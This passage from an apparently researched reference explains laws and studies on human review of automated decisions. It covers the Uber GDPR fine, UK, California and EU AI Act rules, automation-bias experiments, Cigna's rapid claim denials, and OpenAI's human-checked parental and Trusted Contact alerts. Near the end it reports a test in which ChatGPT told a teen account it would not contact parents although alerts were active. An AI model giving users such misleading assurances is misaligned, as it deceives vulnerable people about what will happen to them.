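Uber disputes both the facts and the size of the fine. Sterling reports that Uber told Reuters its suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never made them permanent without human review. It also denied ever automating permanent removals for low ratings. But Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*, reports Uber as saying that it "no longer" deactivates accounts permanently through automated systems alone. This implies that it once did, though the phrase may be the reporter's. Uber's published defence of the temporary suspensions addresses how long they lasted, but not whether a human took part.

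Uber also says that the violations affected few drivers, since it removed only 126 people in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That count covers one year out of several and leaves out everyone whom the software suspended temporarily, whether for low ratings or suspected fraud. Dividing the fine by 126 gives about €6.5 million per driver, which sounds disproportionate, but outsiders can't calculate a fair figure because, as PPC Land notes, the AP has not published the total number of drivers affected. In any case, the fine depends heavily on the size of the company. The GDPR caps such fines at 4 percent of worldwide annual turnover, and Uber's turnover in 2025 was about €44.5 billion, so the AP could have imposed up to €1.78 billion.

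Uber has appealed. There is no final court decision yet, and Uber has stopped the violations, according to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a notice of 8 October 2026 from the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's data protection authorities. A final decision could take years, as Uber is still contesting the fines from 2023 and 2024. The fine may also be reduced. By May 2026, close to 40 percent of the €7.1 billion in announced GDPR fines had been annulled or were being challenged, according to an analysis that PPC Land cites.

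The brief suspensions may be the most important part of the appeal for other platforms. If a court decides that losing a few days' income is not a "similarly significant" effect, a platform could let its software suspend people and have staff review the case afterwards. If the AP wins, someone will have to review the case before the suspension, unless an exception applies.

A newer EU law may make that question less important for people who work through platforms. IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026) points to the Platform Work Directive, which member states had to write into national law by 2 December 2026. The directive requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. Unlike Article 22, it makes no exception for consent or for what a contract requires.

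### The United Kingdom's Articles 22A to 22D

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but on 5 February 2026 it replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. A British operator may now let software make most significant decisions without meeting one of Article 22's three exceptions, though it still needs a lawful ground for using the data. Tighter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data.

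In return, the operator must provide the four safeguards in Article 22C. One is information about the decision, and the other three closely match those in the EU's version.

The ICO's distinction between human involvement and human intervention determines who gets these safeguards. If an employee was meaningfully involved before the decision, it was not solely automated and Article 22C doesn't apply. If nobody was involved, or the involvement was only a formality, the affected person can ask for human intervention afterwards. A lender that claims a person was meaningfully involved is therefore also claiming that the applicant has no right to human intervention under Article 22C.

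Article 22A makes that claim harder to sustain when the lender relies on a score. The provision, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces as *Article 22A*, requires anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful to consider how far the decision was reached through profiling. This points in the same direction as the SCHUFA judgment, but profiling is only one factor, and a lender could still show that its staff weighed the score against other evidence.

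The ICO gives operators one month to act on a request, and up to three if the case is complex or the person has made several requests. None of the four safeguards requires the operator to suspend the decision in the meantime. Someone appealing a refused credit card can probably wait that long, but a driver without an income might have found other work or fallen behind on the rent by the time the answer comes.

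The ICO's guidance was still a draft in June 2026, three months after its last update, so details such as what a reviewer should look at may change. The four safeguards are in the legislation, so they won't change with the guidance. In the draft, the ICO's *What rights do people have?* (2026) lists three occasions when operators have to tell people about automated decisions: when the operator first collects someone's data, when that person asks for it, and when the operator makes such a decision.

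### California and Colorado

California's privacy regulator has written rules for automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT). They cover significant decisions about lending and other financial services, housing, education, work and health care. California approved the rules in September 2025, and according to Rijo, the ADMT duties apply from 1 January 2027.

By default, the rules let consumers opt out of a business's use of the technology for significant decisions about them. A business doesn't have to offer this choice if it lets consumers appeal to a human reviewer instead, so the rules don't require human review in every case.

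If a business chooses the appeal, the reviewer must "consider the information provided by the consumer in support of their appeal", "know how to interpret and use the output" of the technology, and "have the authority to change the decision based on their analysis". This wording comes from *7221(b)(1)(A)*, a copy of the provision on the compliance website myctrl.tools.

The EU leaves most of the detail of human review to guidelines, while California puts it in the regulation itself. An employee who can only pass on the computer's answer doesn't qualify as a reviewer. If an applicant sends a receipt for a debt that the lender wrongly counted, the reviewer has to take it into account. But the reviewer "may" consult other sources and doesn't have to, so an applicant who can't prove the mistake depends on the reviewer's willingness to look further. The provision also sets no minimum time for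 a review.

Colorado passed a broader AI law in 2024. Under that version, a person who received an adverse decision about something such as a job or a loan would get the reasons, a chance to correct wrong data, and an appeal with human review where technically feasible. The legislature postponed the start from February to 30 June 2026, and lawmakers then worked on a narrower replacement, so the 2024 text may not reflect the rights people in Colorado have today.

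### The EU AI Act

The GDPR and the British rules leave a gap when an employee makes the final decision but relies on software. The EU's AI Act of 2024 fills part of it. The Act's main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including those that assess creditworthiness, screen job applicants, manage workers or determine who gets public benefits.

Article 14 requires the companies that build these systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. This includes being able to interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias. The AP drew on this article in its consultation draft, because it treats human oversight as a protection against the harm that algorithmic decisions can do.

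Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to tell those affected that such a system is making decisions about them or helping to make them. Article 86 gives the affected person a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

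These duties apply even when a person signs off every case. The applicant whose file an employee read has no right to a review under Article 22, but could still ask what part the software played. Article 86 entitles them only to an explanation and doesn't oblige anyone to reconsider the refusal.

Several of the cases in this reference fall outside the high-risk list. The list does not include the systems that AI companies use to ban customers or alert parents, and its entry on credit scoring expressly excludes financial fraud detection. So a bank's fraud software may freeze an account without triggering Article 86, although Article 22 of the GDPR may still apply.

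The duties in Articles 14 and 26 were due to apply to these systems from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest. Article 86 is in a different chapter, but it depends on the same definition of high-risk systems, which the proposal would also postpone. Someone refused a bank loan in late 2026 may therefore not be able to rely on any of the three articles.

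### Prohibition or permission

At the same time, the Commission proposed changing Article 22. According to PPC Land, the new text would list the conditions under which automated decisions are allowed, instead of stating a right not to be subject to them. It would also clarify that an operator may rely on software alone even if a person could have made the decision. This would settle a dispute about the contract exception, which critics can argue never applies because automation isn't "necessary" if an employee could do the job. The proposal had not changed the law by mid-October 2026, when Rijo still described Article 22 in its original form.

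The table shows what would happen if a lender's software refused a loan and no employee looked at the application.

| Place | May the software decide alone? | What can the applicant demand afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Only if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the applicant has explicitly consented | A human review, a chance to give their view and a way to contest the refusal |
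| United Kingdom | Yes, with tighter limits for sensitive data | The same, along with information about the decision |
| California, from 2027 | Yes, unless the applicant has used a right to opt out | An appeal to a qualified reviewer, if the lender offers this instead of an opt-out |

The applicant's position after the refusal is much the same in the EU and Britain, but the two differ on whether the lender has to justify using software alone to make the decision.

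Before the GDPR took effect, banks argued for permitting automated decisions. *Automated individual decision-making and profiling* (2017), the European Banking Federation's response to the draft guidelines, argues that human decisions are often biased and that automated ones can be fairer and more accurate. If that is true of a particular lender, making an employee decide every application would leave some applicants worse off. Jisc's *2017* (2017), a response from the organisation that provides digital services to British universities, warns that a ban would lead operators to rely too much on consent. This objection is serious because a person who needs a loan will tick whatever box the lender gives them, and the lender can then automate the decision much as it would have without a ban.

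Reviewers' limited time is another argument for permission. If the law requires a check of every refusal, the operator's staff have to review thousands of cases, most of them clear, and can give each only a few seconds. A lender that reviews only contested refusals can give each one half an hour. Contested refusals are also more likely to be wrong, since applicants often have facts that the software lacks.

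But this works only if people contest wrong decisions, and they may not know that they can. An AP survey reported by PPC Land found that nearly two in five Dutch residents did not know about their right to human intervention in automated decisions. A clear notice would inform more people of that right, but the Uber drivers did not get one. A prohibition protects people who have never heard of it, and an authority can enforce it without waiting for each of them to complain.

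The prohibition also makes it possible to prevent the harm, because a person checks the decision before it is made, whereas a later review can only end the harm. Under the British rules, Uber could probably have let its software suspend drivers, as long as it told them and offered a human review afterwards. The AP's finding about missing information would have had a close equivalent in Britain, but its main finding would not. An innocent driver would have got the account back, perhaps within a month, with no guarantee of compensation for lost fares.

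Allowing automated decisions with safeguards is therefore easier to defend when the operator can fully reverse the decision, such as refusing a store card to someone who can wait for an answer. The case for requiring human review beforehand is stronger if the decision cuts off someone's income, and stronger still for an alert to a parent, which nobody can take back. Even for such alerts, the EU's rule is not absolute. The Working Party's guidelines, in Hunton Andrews Kurth's summary, accept solely automated decisions about children in some circumstances, such as to protect a child's welfare. An operator could argue that an urgent alert about self-harm should not wait for a reviewer.

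## Whether human reviewers correct the machine's errors

A legal duty to review a decision helps the affected person only if the reviewer notices and reverses mistaken decisions. The calculation of which cases are worth a reviewer's time assumed that reviewers are always right. In experiments, reviewers miss many of the software's errors and sometimes overrule it when it is correct.

### How much depends on the reviewer

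In the earlier example, software that looked for users planning violence produced about 900 correct flags and 10,000 false ones. Suppose a careful reviewer and a careless reviewer each confirm 95 percent of the correct flags, but the careful one confirms 10 percent of the false flags and the careless one confirms 60 percent.

| Review | Real cases confirmed | False alarms confirmed | Confirmed flags that are right |
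|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer approves everything unread | 900 | 10,000 | 8% |
| Careless reviewer | 855 | 6,000 | 12% |
| Careful reviewer | 855 | 1,000 | 46% |

Even after the careful review, more than half of the people with a confirmed flag have done nothing wrong. The careless reviewer clears 4,000 innocent users, but about seven in eight of the flags they confirm are wrong. Both dismiss the same 45 real cases, so an operator that only checks whether dangerous users are missed would rate both reviewers equally.

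### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes two forms of automation bias. People make *errors of commission* when they follow the system's wrong advice, and *errors of omission* when they fail to act because the system didn't alert them. For example, a moderator makes an error of omission by overlooking a threat in a conversation that the software flagged only as spam.

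The opposite tendency is *algorithm aversion*, the rejection of good advice because it comes from a machine. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which people rejected an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it outperformed people overall. The same reviewer can make both errors at different times, accepting wrong flags and rejecting correct ones.

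In experiments in 2019, Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked people to predict how defendants would behave if released before trial. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, reports that participants who saw an algorithm's recommendation predicted more accurately than those who did not, but still did significantly worse than the algorithm alone. According to Green, participants were usually wrong about when to depart from the advice, and they showed racial bias in how they used it. In later work, Green and Chen found that a risk score led people to give more weight to risk relative to other considerations, without realising it. Reviewers may therefore think they have judged a case independently when the software has changed what they pay attention to.

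Seeing the machine's answer first contributes to this through *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to the first figure one hears. Researchers measure it with the *weight of advice*:

weight = (final answer − own first answer) / (advice − own first answer).

If a reviewer would have put the risk at 40 percent but settles on 50 after seeing the software's estimate of 60, they have moved halfway towards the advice and given it a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means they ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. Some movement is sensible, since a second opinion contains information, but people also move towards advice that is wrong.

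In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested 28 trained pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts first worked alone, and two weeks later repeated the task with an AI's estimates on the screen. In each round, they judged half of the images under a time limit. The AI improved their estimates overall. But in about 7 percent of cases, an expert who had been right when working alone switched to a wrong answer after seeing a wrong suggestion. Earlier medical studies had found rates of 6 to 11 percent. These rates are low partly because experts can make this mistake only when the software is wrong, so they would rise with worse software.

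The time limit did not make these switches more frequent, but it made the resulting answers worse. It also gave the AI's estimate more influence, which already had nearly as much as the expert's own. Other research on time pressure is mixed. Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which people relied more on automation when short of time and another in which they relied on it less.

Experience seems to protect reviewers somewhat, but not reliably. The more experienced pathologists depended less on the AI, but the EDPS describes a study of 27 radiologists reading 50 mammograms in which accuracy fell significantly when the AI suggested the wrong category. Radiologists at every level of experience were susceptible.

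Quotas give reviewers another reason to agree with the system. A reviewer who has to finish 200 cases a day can confirm a flag with one click, while rejecting it may mean filling in a form or persuading a supervisor. The EDPS also points out that reviewers may fear the consequences of overriding a system that later proves right. If they confirm a wrong flag, they at least share the blame with the software.

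### What happens when disagreeing takes more work

Beck and colleagues tested how extra work affected 2,784 people recruited online. Each participant saw ten tables from company reports, each with a figure for the company's greenhouse gas emissions that supposedly came from an AI, and had to say whether the figure was correct. The researchers had actually written the figures themselves. They scored answers for only the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong figure.

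Half of the participants only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, while the other half also had to enter the right one. The extra step made people miss more errors, but it also made them less likely to mark correct figures as wrong. Overall accuracy was slightly higher with the extra step, at 68 percent compared with 66, but the difference disappeared in a fuller statistical analysis.

Although accuracy changes little, the mistakes affect different people. If the suggestions were bans, more work for the reviewer would leave more innocent users banned and fewer guilty users unbanned. An operator that requires a written reason for rejecting a flag but not for confirming it should expect the same result.

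Showing people three wrong suggestions at the start did not make them more alert later, and offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth did not improve accuracy. The bonus was only £0.75, so a larger one might have a different effect. People's attitudes to AI mattered more than either change. Those who had expressed scepticism about AI in a survey a week earlier caught more errors than those who liked it, but they also rejected more correct figures.

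The kind of error mattered most. Participants caught 82 percent of the figures with a typing mistake and about 77 percent of those taken from the wrong row or year, but only 31 percent when spotting the mistake required understanding the reporting rules. Content moderators may face a similar gap. They can easily see that the software has flagged the wrong account, but they need to know a dialect or subculture to see that a threatening sentence is a joke.

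### Whether oversight reduces discrimination

If software treats one group worse than another, a reviewer could notice the pattern and correct it. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 528 people in the United States who screened job applications. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and pick three candidates. The researchers matched four qualified candidates for quality. Two were White, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the group. The fifth was unqualified and was included to catch participants who weren't paying attention.

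Every participant first chose without AI, then with neutral recommendations and with recommendations biased in the same direction at two levels. The table gives the estimated share of choices for high-status jobs that had a White majority.

| AI recommendations | Choices with a White majority |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| Neutral | 49% |
| Moderately favour White candidates | 75% |
| Recommend only White candidates | 90% |
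| Moderately favour the other group | 25% |
| Recommend only the other group | 9% |

When the software was moderately biased, people picked White candidates almost exactly as often as the software recommended them. People who thought the recommendations were poor followed them too. When the software recommended only non-White candidates for high-status jobs, these people were about 45 percentage points less likely to choose a White majority than without AI.

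Because the candidates were equally qualified, participants could follow the AI without choosing anyone worse, and many may have used it to break a tie. The experiment doesn't show that they would have hired an incompetent person on the AI's advice, but it does show how bias can get past a reviewer who sees one choice at a time, since each choice looks reasonable on its own.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a comparable experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, which Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Each participant chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, for a job or a loan, and earned money according to how an applicant they had chosen performed. Of the participants, 460 had no AI, 474 had a "fair" AI that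 ignored gender and nationality, and 477 had a "generic" AI that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the last group that relying on this AI might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the fair AI and the generic AI equally often. Even when the AI rated one applicant clearly higher, they picked that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the advice. This weak influence still changed their choices. Without AI, they favoured women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI they discriminated against women. The generic AI also shifted their choices against Italians, while the fair AI did not remove their existing nationality bias.

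Gaudeul and colleagues attribute the results to algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, because participants overrode the AI partly to suit their own preferences. The participants let some of the generic AI's discrimination through and added their own to the fair AI's advice. In interviews afterwards, they said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override. In the Commission's own summary, EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

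Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, found that human recruiters produced candidate lists that were fairer by gender than those of the AI alone, and that the lists were fairer still when people deliberated more. Whether a reviewer reduces discrimination therefore depends on whether the software or the reviewer is more biased, and on how much thought the reviewer gives each case.

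### Green's argument against relying on oversight

Green believes that rules requiring human oversight can do harm even when everyone follows them. He examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on governments' use of algorithms. Of these, 20 restrict "solely" automated decisions, 14 emphasise human discretion and seven require "meaningful" human input.

1. Governments want to use algorithms that make mistakes, treat groups unequally or ignore relevant circumstances.
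2. The rules allow this on the condition that a person oversees the individual decisions.
3. People can't reliably provide this oversight.
4. The flaws therefore remain, but the algorithm now seems safe, so it faces less scrutiny than it would have without the rule.
5. When something goes wrong, agency leaders and suppliers can blame the employee who approved the decision, although they chose the system and the employee did not.

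For the second and fourth steps, Green uses a Wisconsin case where the state's supreme court let judges consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing. The court worried about errors and bias in the score, and relied on the judges' discretion to deal with them. It also upheld the sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, since the score has no purpose if it isn't allowed to change any sentence, and if it does change sentences, it needs to be good enough for that use.

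Detroit police wrongfully arrested a Black man after a false match by facial recognition software. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the software's suppliers also blamed its users. Yet the chief had admitted that the software was wrong 96 percent of the time. The detective should have checked the match, but more senior officials had decided to give detectives such an unreliable tool.

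The argument depends mostly on the third step, for which the evidence is strong but incomplete. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations. But Green mentions a study of a child welfare tool in Pennsylvania whose staff overrode many of its errors, and *Man and machine* reports that some judges do better than the algorithm that advises them. The research is also generally weak in one respect, because most controlled studies use artificial checking tasks and indirect measures of performance, according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). Online participants who judge ten tables lack a professional moderator's training and don't experience the boredom of the job.

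A reviewer can be useful without being reliable. The careful reviewer in the example clears 9,000 innocent people, which protects them if the operator would otherwise have let the software act alone. But if the operator would otherwise have abandoned software whose flags are wrong 92 percent of the time, the reviewer legitimises a bad system, and the other 1,000 innocent people come to harm as a result.

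Green accepts that training reviewers and giving them time may help, but cites research in which training reduced automation bias without eliminating it. Explanations of the software's reasoning sometimes made people trust wrong recommendations more. Green also objects that an agency adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the agency's staff, then asks the same staff to spot the algorithm's mistakes. This objection is weaker when the reviewer has information that the software lacks, such as a receipt or a conversation with the affected person.

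Others reply that operators should test oversight before relying on it. Walter (2023), in a policy brief for the German research institute ZEW, argues against relying on human oversight if tests show that it fails to prevent harm or increases it. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) contrasts checking compliance with the EU's AI Act by checklist and by experiment. A checklist can confirm that a reviewer has been trained and has a stop button, while an experiment can measure whether the reviewer detects and overrides wrong outputs.

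This is close to Green's proposal, which would require an agency to justify its use of an algorithm and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. Green goes further by requiring public approval before the agency may start, and would ban some uses, including facial recognition by the police. Even good reviewers would not make those uses acceptable, because the objection is to what the system does when it works as intended.

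### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

At Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States, doctors signed off on automated denials with almost no review. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it for medical reasons. The news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum obtained internal records of a Cigna system called PXDX, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", which compared each test or treatment with a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna considered it acceptable and marked mismatches for denial. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors used the system to deny more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

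Cigna's doctors spent about 100 hours in total on all 300,000 denials, or about 1.2 seconds on each. Spending five minutes on each would have taken 25,000 hours. Former employees said that the doctors signed denials in batches without opening the patients' files, and one described getting through 50 in ten seconds. Cigna sent its doctors a monthly scorecard of how many cases they had handled. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months.

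According to the former employees, these doctors never saw the patient files that could have given them grounds to reject the machine's answer. Automation bias doesn't explain this well, because a biased reviewer overlooks grounds that are available. Without the files, more training in critical thinking would have made no difference.

An ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay many small claims without question. PXDX removed most of that cost. When Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PXDX list in 2014, it expected to deny 17,800 claims a year that it had previously paid, saving about $2.4 million. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created the list, said it identified claims that Cigna had a right to refuse and that reviewing each one by hand would be inefficient.

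Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said that PXDX was designed to speed up payment for routine screenings with the correct diagnosis codes. It said it was "incorrect" to say that doctors could reject claims without examining them, but declined to explain what the doctors did examine. It also said that the reviews take place after treatment, so no patient is denied care. However, a patient whose claim is rejected still has to pay for the test.

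In July 2023, Cigna members sued the company in a federal court in California. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), the plaintiffs accuse Cigna of using its PXDX algorithm to deny thousands of claims "en masse without meaningful medical review". According to The Hospitalist, Cigna replied that the technology verifies coding. The judge later narrowed the case because some claims came too late and three plaintiffs lacked standing to claim that Cigna had used PXDX to deny their treatment, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*.

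The central question in the lawsuit against Cigna, whether a review of about a second satisfies the law, is still open. Two named plaintiffs remained by August 2026, when both sides filed a *Joint Stipulation and Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Cigna had by then handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. Under the proposed timetable, the plaintiffs would ask by 29 October 2026 for permission to sue on behalf of a wider class of members, and Cigna would respond by 11 January 2027. The trial is set for 30 November 2027. A similar class action is under way in Connecticut.

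### Designs that improve review

One of the better-supported remedies is to hide the software's answer until the reviewer has made a preliminary decision. Green cites two studies, one by Green and Chen, in which this improved the joint decisions of people and algorithms. The operator also gets a record of both answers, and can use it to calculate the weight of advice for each reviewer and see who simply switches to the software's view.

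Hiding the score isn't quite enough for flagged cases, because a moderator knows that everything in the queue has a flag, so the operator would have to mix in some unflagged cases. The method also takes time, since the reviewer does the whole job before seeing the software's answer. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes workshops in which participants were supposed to oversee an AI that marked students' tests. They mostly marked the tests themselves and compared the results with the AI's. This used up the time the AI was meant to save, and most of them disliked the work.

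A second reviewer can help a great deal if the two people make their mistakes independently. Suppose the operator acts only when two careful reviewers both confirm a flag. They would confirm about 812 of the 900 real cases and only 100 of the 10,000 false alarms, so 89 percent of the confirmed flags would be right, compared with 46 percent after one review. However, they would also dismiss 88 real cases, up from 45 with one reviewer. If the same posts mislead both reviewers, the second review changes nothing and the share of correct flags stays at 46 percent.

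Reviewers who see the same label may not be independent. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), a study with simulated flights, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to follow wrong automated instructions. Training about automation bias reduced these errors, but not errors of omission, in which people miss a problem that the automation fails to flag. The crews worked together, so the study did not test a second reviewer who judges the case separately. When Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test for one patient, Nick van Terheyden, another Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, but an outside doctor then found the test justified.

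Planted test cases are flags that the operator knows to be wrong and slips into the normal queue. Fifty are enough to tell the two reviewers in the example apart, because the careful one would confirm about five and the careless one about 30. The ICO's *Human review*, part of an audit toolkit, suggests a version called "mystery shopping", which uses deliberately misleading information. It gives no figures on whether such tests make reviewers more careful, so their proven use is to measure performance. The tests also have to include difficult errors. Judging by the experiment of Beck and colleagues, reviewers would score 82 percent on a test made up of typing mistakes but might catch only 31 percent of the errors that require expertise.

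A minimum time per case would rule out reviews like Cigna's, but the evidence that it would do more is weak. Beck and colleagues found almost no simple correlation between the time people took and their accuracy. When they adjusted for other differences, they found that slower participants caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. Neither result shows what happens when an operator imposes a minimum, and a reviewer with nothing more to read can wait it out. A limit on caseload is more promising because it removes the reason to hurry, and the ICO recommends a manageable caseload and enough staff.

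Operators can also measure how often reviewers disagree with the software. The ICO expects them to log every override with the reasons for it, and to have a way to re-examine the work of a "rogue" reviewer. The right rate of disagreement depends on how accurate the flags are. In the example, the careful reviewer rejects 83 percent of them and the careless one 37 percent. A manager who saw only the 37 percent figure might take it as a sign of independent judgment.

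A high override rate doesn't prove that reviewers are correcting errors. Green cites evidence from several American jurisdictions that judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and that they were often harsher towards Black defendants than towards White defendants with the same score. To tell whether overrides help or harm, the operator needs a reliable answer for at least a sample of cases, for example from a specialist who reads the full file without seeing the score or the first reviewer's decision. The sample has to include confirmed flags as well as overrides, because a log of overrides omits wrong flags that the reviewer accepted.

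## Alerts that a person checks before they are sent

At OpenAI, a person reviews three kinds of messages before they are sent: alerts to the parents of teenagers who use ChatGPT, alerts to a contact an adult user has chosen, and reports to the police. OpenAI cannot take back any of these messages once they are sent.

### From a teenager's message to a parent's phone

OpenAI introduced its parental alerts in September 2025. At the time, parents who said ChatGPT had played a role in their child's death were suing the company, according to Awesome Capital's *For 2nd time in a month, OpenAI rolls out parental controls* (2025), a repost of a WIRED article.

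OpenAI can alert a parent only if the parent and teenager have linked their ChatGPT accounts. Either of them can send the invitation, and the other has to accept it. A parent can link to several teenagers, but a teenager can link to only one parent or guardian. Linking turns the alerts on, although OpenAI warns that they may take a few hours to start working.

According to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025), when software detects signs that a teenager may be thinking about self-harm, a small team of specially trained people reviews the situation. If they see signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parents by email, text message and push alert, unless the parents have opted out.

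These reviewers check each alert before it is sent, so when they fall behind, a parent doesn't learn that a child may be in danger. At launch, parents could expect alerts within hours of the flag, according to the article that Awesome Capital reposted. By October 2026, OpenAI had committed to sending them in less than an hour, according to a company statement in Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026).

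The alert names the general type of concern and may point to support resources. OpenAI withholds the conversation, and its support staff won't provide the transcript if a parent asks. Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth well-being, told WIRED that parents need enough information to act, but that a conversation "can also include other sensitive information". Without the transcript, the parent can't check the reviewer's judgment. A parent who reads that a prompt "may be related to suicide" has to ask the teenager whether it described a plan or repeated a song lyric.

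### Bans for violence and signs of eating disorders

OpenAI extended the alerts twice in 2026. Since July it has told linked parents when it bans a teenager's account for violent activity. According to a note on the change in the Swedish edition of OpenAI's launch announcement, *Vi presenterar föräldrainställningar* (2025), these alerts are not meant to cover fiction, gaming, discussion of news or politics, general anger or abstract questions.

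In August, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) promised alerts about eating disorders. ChatGPT for Teens is a set of safeguards and study features for users who say they are under 18 or whom OpenAI's software estimates to be. The alerts didn't start until 10 September, more than three weeks after the announcement, according to *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), a risk assessment by Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that campaigns for children's safety online. Parents who had read the announcement could have been relying on alerts that did not exist yet. The alerts cover only ordinary chats, not ChatGPT's Work and Codex tools.

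OpenAI has weakened its promise of human review for alerts about violence. An earlier help page, *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, said that trained reviewers evaluate whether violent conversations may require action against the account. The newer page says only that review processes for closed accounts "may differ". OpenAI may not have changed its practice, since its general description of enforcement still says that people assess flagged accounts. But a parent can no longer tell from the help page whether anyone read the conversation before OpenAI banned the account and sent the alert.

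A teenager who is mistakenly banned in this way loses their account, and a parent learns that the company considered the teenager violent. If an appeal succeeds, OpenAI can restore the account but can't undo the disclosure to the parent.

### Trusted Contact

The same WIRED article called it "highly unlikely" that OpenAI would offer similar protections to adults, because of the company's privacy concerns. About seven months later OpenAI did so, but it let adults choose who would receive the alert (OpenAI, *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, 2026).

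The user names one other adult, such as a friend, a relative or a carer. That person receives an invitation explaining the role and has a week to accept it. If they decline or don't reply, the feature stays off and the user can pick someone else.

Software then monitors the user's conversations for talk of suicide that suggests a serious safety concern. When it finds some, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to reach out to the contact directly and suggests ways to begin. A small team of trained people then reviews the case, aiming to finish in under an hour. If they see a serious concern, the contact gets a short message by email, text, WhatsApp or inside ChatGPT.

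The sample message in OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* says that the user discussed suicide in a way that may indicate a serious concern, and asks the contact to reach out. It also says that OpenAI's systems may misread a conversation and that the contact is not responsible for keeping the user safe. It contains no details or transcripts of the chat.

On the same page, OpenAI commits not to send a conversation for human review or notify the contact unless the user gets the warning first. The user therefore knows beforehand that a stranger may read the conversation, and has time to call the contact and explain.

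### Consent, warning and objection

The two kinds of alert have much in common, but an adult has more control than a teenager.

| | Alerts to parents | Trusted Contact |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | One parent or guardian, after both sides agree to link | One adult whom the user picks and who accepts |
| Triggers | Self-harm, disordered eating, a ban for violence | Suicide |
| Warning to the user before review | OpenAI's help pages mention none | Always |
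| Human check | Yes for self-harm and disordered eating; may differ for bans | Yes, for every alert |
| What the recipient learns | The type of concern, with no transcript | The same |
| How the user can leave | Unlink the accounts, which OpenAI reports to the parent | Remove the contact |

A teenager's consent to linking accounts may not be entirely free, because the parent may own the phone or pay for the subscription and can make linking a condition of using ChatGPT. The teenager can unlink at any time, but the parent then gets a notification. This protects a child in crisis who wants to avoid supervision, but it also makes unlinking harder for a child who only wants privacy.

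OpenAI's help pages on parental controls don't mention any message to the teenager when a reviewer opens a conversation or when an alert goes to the parent. Many teenagers would therefore first learn of an alert from a parent. The pages do list other messages, which go to the parent when the teenager unlinks and to both when the account moves to the adult version.

Some teenagers may even expect that their parents won't be alerted. In September 2026, Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT with the account of a fictional 16-year-old, with a linked parent and alerts switched on. It reports that ChatGPT described itself as nonjudgmental and said that it wouldn't contact parents. The reply could be defended narrowly, since OpenAI's staff decide on alerts and the chatbot doesn't, but a frightened 16-year-old probably wouldn't make that distinction. A teenager who agreed to the link months ago and then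 gets this answer has not given informed consent to an alert that follows.

One argument for not warning teenagers is based on a risk that OpenAI accepts for adults. A teenager who knows that a parent will hear within the hour might stop talking, leave the house or do something rash, but an adult in crisis could do the same.

Neither adults nor teenagers can appeal against an alert, because an appeal would come too late. An adult who gets the warning can remove the contact in the settings, but OpenAI doesn't say on either of its two pages about the feature whether this stops an alert that is already under review. A teenager who gets no warning has no similar chance to object. OpenAI offers a formal appeal only for account bans.

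### When OpenAI goes to the police

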